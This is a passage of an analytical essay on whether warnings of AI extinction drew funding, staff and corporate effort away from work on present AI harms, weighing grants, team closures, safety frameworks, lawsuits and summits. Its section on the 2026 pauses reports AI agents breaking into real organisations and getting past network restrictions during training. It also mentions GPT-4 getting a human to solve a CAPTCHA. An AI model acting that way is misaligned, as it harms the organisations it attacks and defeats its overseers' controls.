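This difference is very large, but it doesn't show that the safety donors took money from anyone else. If Moskovitz had spent his fortune on something unrelated to AI, the gap would disappear, but DAIR would have no more money than it does now.

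The totals also measure different things. Coefficient's figure covers one year's commitments, including multi-year grants such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Humanity AI's figure is a five-year pledge. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) explains that members also make "aligned" grants from their own portfolios, which began before the pooled fund did. The $18 million therefore does not show that the coalition has delivered under 4% of its pledge.

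The aligned grants make the $500 million hard to interpret. The founders promise new investments, but Ford has funded the Algorithmic Justice League since 2019, and a renewal it would have made anyway could count towards the pledge. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) reports that members need to fund only one of the five areas, so a foundation could meet its obligation by helping schools use AI well, without funding any research on discrimination. Kinfolk Tech, one of the first grantees, uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. This may be good work, but few of the critics who complained about lost resources had it in mind.

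Other large sums have even less to do with present harms. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders announced in 2025 that they would spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for people such as public defenders and social workers. Such projects compete with research on AI's harms for the same foundations' attention, and would do so even if nobody had warned of extinction.

Humanity AI's founders complain that a few companies and their leaders are making decisions that affect everybody. They don't mention extinction in their announcement, so they may have acted only out of concern about those companies. Attention to catastrophic risk is slightly more likely to have helped with an earlier pledge. On 1 November 2023, the day the UK opened its AI Safety Summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The summit gave them an audience,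 though they had presumably already planned to spend the money.

### The same donor before and after

Checking whether a single donor's grants for work on present harms fell after the warnings began is more informative. The blogger who studied Google searches in 2023 also tabulated grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three ethics organisations. His table shows that Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million in 2021, to cover five years, and $1.33 million in 2023, to cover three. The annual amount rose from about $0.11 million to $0.44 million in the months when critics were complaining that warnings of extinction were taking their resources.

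The first entry for *Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League* in the Ford Foundation's grant database is $212,000 for one year from May 2019. In 2020 Ford gave $121,330 in April and another $78,670 in August. The yearly rate in 2021 was therefore unusually low, and using it as the baseline exaggerates the later rise. However, the 2021 grant ran until March 2026, so it overlapped with the 2023 grant. In October 2025 Ford approved a further $710,144 for two years.

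The table below shows the total value of the grants running at each time, assuming the League spends each one at a steady rate. It leaves out a few months when some grants ended and others began.

| Period | Ford grants running | Combined rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 – April 2020 | 2019 | $212,000 |
| August 2020 – March 2021 | Both from 2020 | $200,000 |
| August 2021 – June 2023 | 2021 | $114,000 |
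| July 2023 – August 2025 | 2021 and 2023 | $557,000 |
| September 2025 – March 2026 | 2021, 2023 and 2025 | $912,000 |
| April – June 2026 | 2023 and 2025 | $798,000 |
| July 2026 – August 2027 | 2025 | $355,000 |

Before adjusting for inflation, Ford's support more than doubled from its 2019 level after the warnings, then fell in July 2026 to about 1.7 times that level. Another grant could raise it again. The table may also overstate the peak. The 2025 grant went through a new fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for a project, and might include unspent money from the 2023 grant, which the table would then count twice.

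MacArthur's support has been steadier. The blogger recorded $500,000 over two years from 2023, while the MacArthur Foundation's *Code for Science and Society* now lists $250,000 for one year. Both work out to $250,000 a year, as does the two-year grant of $500,000 that the foundation's *Allied Media Projects* lists for 2026.

DAIR's grants can be compared in the same way, leaving out money for particular projects.

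| Funder of DAIR | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year | 2025 grant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | $333,000 | $550,000 | $714,000 |
| MacArthur | $500,000 | $491,000 | $436,000 |

The Ford Foundation's latest grant to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), recorded in *General Support*, was $1.25 million for 21 months. The MacArthur Foundation's latest, recorded in *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, was $800,000 for 22 months. Together the two foundations were giving DAIR 38% more a year in 2025 than in 2021, without adjusting for inflation, although MacArthur's annual rate fell by 13%. This is the only decline of its kind in these records, and MacArthur does not seem to have lost interest, since it co-chairs Humanity AI, whose pooled fund gave DAIR another $500,000 in 2026.

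DAIR also received $1 million over three years through a Ford Foundation grant, *Core support for the Huniki Federation initiative*, to support a cooperative of African language technology start-ups. Counting this grant would make DAIR look even better funded, but the money is for building language services and can't be spent on investigating a face-recognition company.

The Ford Foundation awarded the AI Now Institute two one-year grants in November 2025: $1,015,000 under *General support for AI Now’s research* and $367,500 under *General support for research on diagnosing the harms*. A prominent critic of the industry could therefore still raise well over $1 million from one foundation, though identifying a trend would require figures for earlier grants.

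DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are among the best-known organisations in AI ethics. A table of their grants would not show a loss of funding for lesser-known groups, such as legal aid offices that help people challenge automated benefit decisions.

Ford was also never likely to start worrying about extinction. Donors that fund both kinds of work are more informative. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a founding member of Humanity AI, also supports meetings where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI. The foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the meetings in 2025, from a budget for special initiatives, and $150,000 in 2026, from a budget labelled "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". The 2026 grant is the closest example of a switch in these records, because a budget for rights and democracy paid for an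 AI safety project, and another applicant to that budget may have gone without. But $150,000 is small for a foundation that has joined a $500 million coalition, and the scientists may also discuss subjects that matter to democracy.

Packard and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation also contributed to an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million set up in late 2023, alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The timing fits the idea that the warnings that spring changed some donors' minds. But McGovern didn't cut its much larger programme of grants for public uses of AI. It gave $73.5 million in 2024 and $75.8 million in 2025. That 3% rise was modest in a year when Coefficient's safety giving doubled, and McGovern might have been expected to do more in a boom. Much of its programme pays for useful applications,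 such as tools for modelling carbon in the ocean, so its total giving doesn't cleanly measure support for work on present harms.

### Government grants

Governments have made much larger cuts to research on present harms than any in the foundations' records. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including projects on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. A project on why face recognition makes more mistakes with darker skin could easily be classed as diversity research, and one on political deepfakes as misinformation research. The cancellations followed the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes and had nothing to do with superintelligence.

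Wired reported in March 2025 that the Trump administration's new instructions for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias" instead. If extinction warnings had been pushing fairness aside within the government, one would have expected the instructions to keep "AI safety".

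By 2026 some US public money was going to topics that safety researchers have long cared about. According to Manifund, AI Forge, a joint programme of the NSF and the military research agency DARPA, funds university work on interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), control, robustness and assurance. Each second-round award is worth about $1.5 million for one year.

NSF funding for fairness research shrank while funding for safety research grew, as the distraction hypothesis predicts, but the stated reasons for these changes suggest a different cause. The warnings may still have made the cuts easier, because an administration that funds some AI safety research can claim to take AI's dangers seriously while ignoring discrimination. But an administration so hostile to diversity programmes probably didn't need that excuse.

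Some research topics are also relevant to both extinction risk and present harms. An auditor can use interpretability tools to find out whether a lending model relies on a proxy for race, and a hospital needs robust diagnostic software whether or not AI threatens human extinction. Research on whether a model would sabotage its own shutdown is less useful to auditors and hospitals.

In the UK, a pooled fund called the Alignment Project offers over £27 million through the government's AI Security Institute. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropies. Nobody has published how much each contributes, so the taxpayers' share could be large or small. The fund has a narrower purpose than most government research programmes, so it won't support a study of automated welfare decisions. Such a study could have lost out if the government took its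 share from an existing programme for social research rather than creating a new budget line.

The European Union has mostly organised its public research around "trustworthy AI". The EU's 2019 expert guidelines use that phrase for systems that are, among other things, robust, transparent and non-discriminatory, so applicants worried about extinction or present harms can compete for funding under the same heading. This arrangement, which predates the 2023 warnings, also makes a shift of money away from present harms hard to detect, because total funding for trustworthy AI can stay the same while the share spent on discrimination falls.

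European philanthropies have continued to fund separate work on present harms. The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offered €2 million in 2026 for campaigns that change how people talk about data centres, jobs and young people's lives, with up to €150,000 for each organisation. Its organisers complain that Big Tech has dominated public understanding of AI for too long, which is close to Whittaker's objection.

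### Where researchers go

Coefficient says that a shortage of staff time is what most limits its work, and that the safety field has more promising projects than people to work on them. When people are scarcer than money, every new grant increases competition for staff. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to attract talented people, and a small accountability group can't match those salaries.

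Some donors pay people directly to change careers. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to anyone moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants of all kinds, worth $9.15 million. It would be strong evidence of displacement if many recipients had previously audited algorithms for discrimination, but BlueDot's totals don't show recipients' earlier work. Coefficient is especially keen to recruit people from the leading AI companies, and moving an engineer from a product team at OpenAI to safety research doesn't take staff from groups like the Algorithmic Justice League.

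The size of the two fields also makes it unlikely that most safety recruits come from ethics. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research published between 2017 and 2022. A growing safety laboratory can find many more candidates among people who make models faster or apply them to medicine than among specialists in fairness. The estimate covers research published before the warnings, so it can't show whether they changed what researchers chose to study.

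Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorship in more than 6,000 papers from 12 machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Over 80% of the collaborations were between researchers in the same community. About 5% of the papers accounted for most of the links between the two communities.

The separation between safety and ethics researchers is only weak evidence that safety isn't drawing many people out of ethics. A person who changes field may stop writing with old colleagues and start writing with new ones, and both sets of papers would count as collaboration within one community. Detecting the move would require following individual authors from year to year and comparing those who were offered safety funding with similar people who weren't. The separation also makes it harder for the two fields to strengthen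 each other. Methods for auditing a model, for example, can serve both fields only if researchers in one read what the other publishes.

Safety funding sometimes pays for work on harm that has already happened. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, helped carry out the independent investigation of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Coefficient's grantmakers have recommended over $70 million for Redwood over two years. The investigation was useful to both sides of the argument about the incident, and it required people who already had the expertise.

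Researchers also change topics when a new kind of AI becomes popular. In 2023 MacArthur paid $19,000 for an event on generative AI run by REAL ML, a network for research on algorithmic accountability. The network had good reason to discuss chatbots that year, but doing so took its members' time away from older systems that score welfare claimants or predict crime. The boom in generative AI is enough to explain this change of topic, without extinction warnings.

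### Donors and the choice of questions

Donors can change what a field studies without taking money from other work, because their funding influences which questions researchers build careers on. Gebru made this argument in late 2022, before the pause letter, when she objected that wealthy people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, were pushing research towards their own idea of AI safety.

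Safety funding is concentrated, as she worried. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed safety money in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026 because other donors are growing too. But Moskovitz's influence extends beyond Coefficient, since he is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large safety donor, recommended in its main 2026 round.

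Coefficient finds most of its grantees through its own research instead of waiting for applications. A typical grant needs approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In September 2026 it published a list of new organisations it would like to exist and invited people to found them. Those that succeed could receive $200 million or more. It automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A young computer scientist equally interested in medical bias and deceptive models can see that work on deceptive models might attract enough money for a whole institute.

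Donors can also withdraw support over what a researcher says. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled the rest of a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth after finding his public statements "objectionable". The company that runs its grant rounds says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". Funders are entitled to set such rules, and some are sensible, but a researcher who depends on a few donors will think about those rules before criticising anyone.

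Safety donors can reasonably reply that governments and companies were paying for little research on losing control of AI, so without these donors the questions would mostly have gone unasked. Humanity AI's members, like all philanthropists, have preferences too. They chose groups that want communities to have more say over technology, and they may be less welcoming to a researcher who thinks the main problem with AI bias is poor statistics.

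Some funders have also tried to spread decisions among more people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 outside recommenders in 2026, and Astralis, a newer foundation, draws on over a dozen donors and accepts no money from major AI companies. Coefficient gives its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants don't depend on how those companies perform.

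Giving away shares deals with a conflict of interest, but Gebru's objection was about judgement. A donor with no financial stake can still be wrong about which dangers matter, and several recommenders may make the same mistake if they come from the same circle. Safety research would suffer first, because a laboratory that depends on Coefficient's money has little reason to investigate whether Coefficient's view of AI is wrong. The danger to research on present harms depends mostly on whether others fund it. Ford, MacArthur and the rest of Humanity AI still do, but an American researcher who loses an NSF grant on algorithmic bias can turn to only a few foundations, and the coalition's open call has $10 million for all of its applicants.

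## What AI companies spend effort on

A foundation can pay for an audit of a chatbot, but only the company that makes the chatbot can change it or take it offline. If extinction warnings change what AI companies do, that could affect present harms more than any loss of grants would. Several of these companies issue such warnings themselves.

### Why companies warn about their own products

The simplest explanation is that executives believe what they say. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. But he thinks they are mostly scared of what they will build within a few years and want somebody to defuse the race (transcript on openparliament.ca). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) describes months of conversations with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who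 sounded increasingly "spooked".

Others see the warnings as advertising. A writer for The Independent called the 2023 extinction statement a "reverse marketing campaign", since a product that could wipe out the world must be very powerful. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) extends the idea to system cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a model and what went wrong. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described how the model got a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, but omitted the prompts and help that people had given the model. No law required OpenAI to publish the card, and the story spread widely.

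A third explanation is that warnings of extinction deflect attention from present harms. When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco executives answered that more research was needed. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives instead talk about a much larger future danger, so that discrimination and deepfakes look small and only the makers of AI seem able to handle it. He thinks they probably noticed that the story worked, and doubts that they planned it in a secret meeting. Emily Bender made much the same argument to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She named environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers as the harms the companies would rather people ignored.

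Each explanation for why executives warn of extinction predicts different conduct. If they sincerely fear catastrophe, they would put staff and computing power into preventing it even when nobody outside is watching, and would sometimes give up revenue. If they are advertising, they would talk about catastrophe around product launches and share sales, spend little on preventing it, and drop the subject when it frightens customers. If they are deflecting attention from present harms, they would raise the subject when regulators or plaintiffs complain about a product already on sale, and would cut the staff who deal with such complaints.

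The decision to keep building AI doesn't settle whether the people building it truly fear it, because frightened people might race to build it first. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) says people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that if they hold back, Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party will build superintelligence instead.

Smith also thinks "it may kill you" is terrible advertising. He imagines a door-to-door salesman whose microwave will paralyse the family that buys it and has a 2 to 25% chance of destroying the human race. The low figure is an estimate by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and the high one is by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Smith's objection applies more to customers than to investors, who, as Gary Marcus argued, may take each warning as an advertisement.

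By 2026, Chris Lehane, who runs public relations and global affairs at OpenAI, was treating the fear of extinction as a problem for the company. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Lehane blamed inflammatory talk from "doomers," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Lehane wants the industry to explain better why AI will be good for people. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* finds this hard to take seriously, because Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies first. But OpenAI had nothing to sell in 2015, so the remark, though flippant, is some evidence that Altman's worry predates any reason to advertise.

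Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that the September warnings came as AI companies were about to list on the stock market. That timing fits the view that the warnings are advertising, but the most prominent one came from Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, believes the companies are acting against their commercial interests, probably out of ideology. If so, neither advertising nor deflection explains the warnings.

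As Swoboda and colleagues point out, deflection would also be a risky strategy, because frightened politicians may regulate more. They cite a 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. This suggests that OpenAI wanted less discussion of danger, though a company could easily suppress reports of its own failings and still talk freely about dangers in the distant future.

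### The teams that closed

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft broke up teams that dealt with the social harms of their products.

| Team | When it closed | Size | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | September 2022 | About 24 | It remained committed to the team's aims |
| Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability | 3–4 November 2022 | All but one person left | It had to shrink its workforce to get onto "a healthy path" |
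| Microsoft, ethics and society | 6 March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 from October 2022 | Product teams now did this work |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Unknown | Staff would be closer to core products |

Three of the four closures came before the pause letter. Meta's first closure followed the company's first fall in revenue since it went public and a drop of more than half in its share price that year (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*).

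Twitter's ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, found evidence of racial bias in the software that cropped users' photographs, and the company stopped using it. Elon Musk then bought Twitter and prepared to dismiss about half of its 7,500 employees, including the whole human rights team, according to Gizmodo (2022). Chowdhury thought ideology also played a part in the cuts. In remarks quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), she complained that people mistook scientific work for some "woke liberal agenda". Musk signed the pause letter five months later. His worry about superintelligence doesn't explain why he dismissed so many other employees, though a critic could point out that he warned of doom after dismissing the people who dealt with bias.

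At Microsoft, a vice president was recorded giving the reason. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes John Montgomery telling the team that pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast was "very very high." An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. Microsoft wanted to take search users from Google, and had told investors that each percentage point of the search market was worth $2 billion a year.

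The team had also warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly. It proposed blocking artists' names as prompts. Employees say Microsoft did not do this before the launch, while Microsoft says it modified the tool in response to their concerns. By the employees' account, Microsoft put the launch ahead of addressing a present harm.

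Meta's Responsible AI team is the only one of the four that closed after the warnings. In its submission to the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Meta (2023) said it continued to invest in the team's work on privacy, fairness and accountability. By 20 November it had disbanded the team. Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023) reports that most members went to generative AI, where Meta was moving its resources. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* explained that the change would bring staff closer to product development. No Meta leader had signed the extinction statement, so extinction warnings are a poor explanation for the cut.

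A company can close its central ethics team and still have more people working on harms than before, if it has added them to other teams. Microsoft told Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, that it had spent six years adding such people to its product teams. Joanna Bryson, a professor of technology ethics, replied that this was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team. The cuts were also small. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* relays a *Financial Times* estimate that companies laid off dozens of ethics staff, among tens of thousands of technology workers. But headcount understates the importance of a team of seven that reviews a product with 100 million users.

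### Superalignment

Critics would have a stronger case if a company had moved staff and computing power from work on present harms to work on extinction risk. The most famous investment in extinction risk was a team that OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike would lead it. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), named human extinction as a possible result of failure and pledged 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured so far. It presented the team as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on bias, disinformation and similar problems.

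Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the computing power. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported that the team got around 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The shortfall is hard to measure because the pledge was vague. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised the compute to the problem over four years, with many teams expected to contribute, so the new team was not guaranteed all of it. The pledge was also for a fifth of OpenAI's original capacity, so OpenAI could keep it while giving the problem a shrinking share of its total compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in 2023 and doubled it every year. Over four years it would have 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units to use. Reserving a fifth of the original capacity for all four years would take 80 units, or 5.3% of the total. If OpenAI meant 20 units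 altogether, the share falls to 1.3%.

But the team lasted less than a year. Even on the less generous reading, the pledge amounts to 5 units out of 100 in the first year of this example, well above 1% or 2%. Unless other teams got the rest, OpenAI fell short of its pledge on either reading.

Bloomberg reported on 17 May 2024 that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research (Goldman, 2024). Leike, who had just resigned, said the company gave the team too few resources and too little say over its work, according to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*. A former researcher said in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on the safety of future, human-level AI had left by August.

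OpenAI had launched a new model, GPT-4o, four days before news broke that the team was gone. The *Washington Post* reported that July that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet the launch date. The parents of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with GPT-4o later blamed the same rush for weak protection of vulnerable users. If both accounts are right, the rush to launch took time from work on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

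The advertising account predicts this outcome, in which a loud pledge was followed by little computing power. The outcome also fits a company where some people were sincere but lost the argument over who got the chips. Leike resigned over the dispute, and Altman later told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety. Under either explanation, Superalignment can't have taken much computing power from work on present harms, because it never received much.

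### What can stop a release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one triggers. Some laws now require such documents.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of these areas, OpenAI is meant to withhold it until safeguards have made the risk acceptable. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI considers harm severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so a single wrongful arrest or suicide never counts. The same revision dropped persuasion from the list, and OpenAI now addresses political manipulation through usage rules and other policies.

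Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar list, which has included harmful manipulation since September 2025. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also concentrates on catastrophic dangers, but it restricts releases less than it used to. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company no longer expects to pause unless it has a significant lead over its competitors.

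System cards, which Google calls model cards, cover more topics. In them, the three companies report tests of how their models respond to requests involving child abuse, hatred or self-harm. OpenAI and Anthropic also test for bias by checking, for example, whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information.

| Risk | Threshold in a safety framework | Reported in system or model cards | Published commitment that can hold back a release |
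|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | All three | All three | OpenAI and Google; weaker at Anthropic |
| Child safety | None | All three | Google's launch thresholds |
| Mental health | None | All three, in varying detail | OpenAI's general promise on model behaviour |
| Bias | None | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic | None |

Google states in the model cards for its recent Gemini models that each one met launch thresholds for child safety set by its own experts. A present harm can apparently block a release, then, though outsiders can't tell how demanding the thresholds are because Google doesn't publish them.

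In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and endorsed users' bad ideas. OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with a model's personality or reliability, as reasons to block a launch, but it did not publish a score that a model must reach.

GPT-4o shows how little a report can do when no rule backs it. OpenAI published the model's system card in August 2024, three months after the model went on sale. In the card, the company discussed the danger that users would become emotionally reliant on the model and recommended further study.

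In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most would presumably have been in distress without ChatGPT, but a slight change in its answers could affect many lives. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for this kind of danger, because it would harm people one at a time. After publishing the estimate, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

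These frameworks are the best evidence for the distraction hypothesis inside companies. People worried about catastrophe did much to design them, and the formal thresholds cover the risks those people worry about. But the frameworks did not displace any published thresholds for bias or self-harm, because the companies had none. Specialists who test whether a model can help make a pathogen might otherwise have spent those hours testing how it responds to suicidal users, or working on the next product. Microsoft's treatment of its ethics team makes product work seem at least as likely.

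### Lawsuits over chatbots and teenagers

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. Within about a day the company announced a pop-up to direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In December two Texas families sued, and the same week Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls.

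A federal judge let Garcia's case go ahead in May 2025. By October Character.AI faced more lawsuits and questions from regulators, and it announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

OpenAI acted almost as fast after it was sued. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, filed the suit on 26 August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the company did not intervene. A week after the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls, which it released by the end of September.

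Some of these safeguards were probably already in preparation, since a separate model for teenagers takes more than three days to design. But the companies repeatedly announced them just after a lawsuit, which suggests that legal pressure and bad publicity determined at least the timing.

Earlier, milder pressure had less effect. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey wrote to Meta to ask about its new chatbots. Meta (2023) answered that generative AI would give everyone who used it, "teens included", new ways to have fun. Two years later Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted the passage after the reporter asked about it, and by the end of that month it was training its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers.

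Executives who wanted to use extinction to deflect attention from present harms had a strong reason to do so during these cases, but in court their companies used more ordinary defences. OpenAI blamed Raine's own "misuse" of ChatGPT, and Character.AI argued that the constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. Kayser-Bril himself notes that when plaintiffs accused Meta and YouTube of designing addictive products, the companies defended themselves as the tobacco industry had, with experts who testified that the evidence was too weak. A judge would be unlikely to accept superintelligence as an answer to a wrongful death claim, so these defences don't rule out deflection in interviews or at summits.

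Character.AI and Meta did not play a prominent part in warning about extinction, yet they protected teenagers no sooner than OpenAI did. If worry about extinction had kept companies from dealing with suicidal users, companies that worried less should have done better. A simpler explanation for the delay is that all three made, or hoped to make, more money the longer people talked to their chatbots.

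### The pauses of 2026

For most of this period, then, products won. In the summer and autumn of 2026 some of them finally had to wait.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic found that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. It halted cyber evaluations by outside firms and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, as Reuters reported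 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

It is hard to say which kind of harm this effort was meant to address, because the break-in was a present harm, involving a loss of privacy, and some people also saw it as an early loss of control. Even a company unconcerned about extinction would want to prevent a repeat, if only to avoid lawsuits, and tighter controls on an agent's internet access address both worries.

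The 150 engineers came from product teams, so the move doesn't appear to have taken anyone away from work on bias or child safety. Microsoft did the opposite in 2023, when it broke up a safety team to speed up products. The move didn't obviously add anyone to work on bias or mental health either, since neither falls under security, reliability or privacy.

The sincere-belief account predicts that a frightened company will sometimes shelve a model even though doing so costs money. A sceptic can answer that "too dangerous to release" is excellent publicity, and that OpenAI had little choice once its agents had attacked another company. OpenAI also began selling GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between two pauses. The deflection account is harder for a sceptic to defend, because the companies were admitting to harm that their models had already done.

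Extinction warnings may have made the pauses easier. An employee who had heard for years about AI escaping human control would recognise the danger at once, and a chief executive who had signed the 2023 statement would look foolish ignoring it. Yet the warnings dated from well before 2023, and OpenAI still left its Superalignment team without the computing power meant for it. OpenAI stopped training only after its agents broke into a real company, much as it announced parental controls only after the Raines sued.

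## Summits and government safety institutes

A summit has only a handful of sessions over a few days, so ministers who spend them on extinction have less time for anything else. Organisers publish the agendas and guest lists, which makes the distraction hypothesis easier to check in governments than in newspapers.

### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* quotes his speech introducing the summit's themes. He spoke of biochemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely.

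The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined AI safety broadly, as the prevention of physical, psychological or economic harm at any scale, from one person to the whole world. But the government restricted the summit mainly to the misuse of frontier AI, such as in biological attacks, and the loss of control over it. It also limited attendance to about 100 people to keep the discussion focused.

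Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published a letter of protest to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, names the organisers as the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and his own campaign, Connected by Data. The signatories called the summit a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks, and complained that the companies building frontier models were trying to shape the rules. They wanted ministers to discuss people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. They also thought that dealing with such harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, a version of the argument that the two concerns complement each other.

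Damini Satija of Amnesty International objected that the agenda favoured the technology industry. In *UK Artificial Intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), she noted that Sunak had just promoted AI as a way to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters". Her example suggests that Sunak wanted more algorithms in the welfare system, not that he had forgotten about them because he was worrying about superintelligence.

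The complaint about who was invited was partly right. The UK government's list of attendees, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 46 academic and civil-society organisations and 40 companies and industry bodies. The Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute were on it, although AI Now had signed the protest letter. So were the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. But no trade union was on the list, and neither was Amnesty or the Open Rights Group. The government had invited people who study present harms but hardly anyone who represents the people harmed. Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, who attended, complained in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that the main conversations left out the workers who label data for AI companies.

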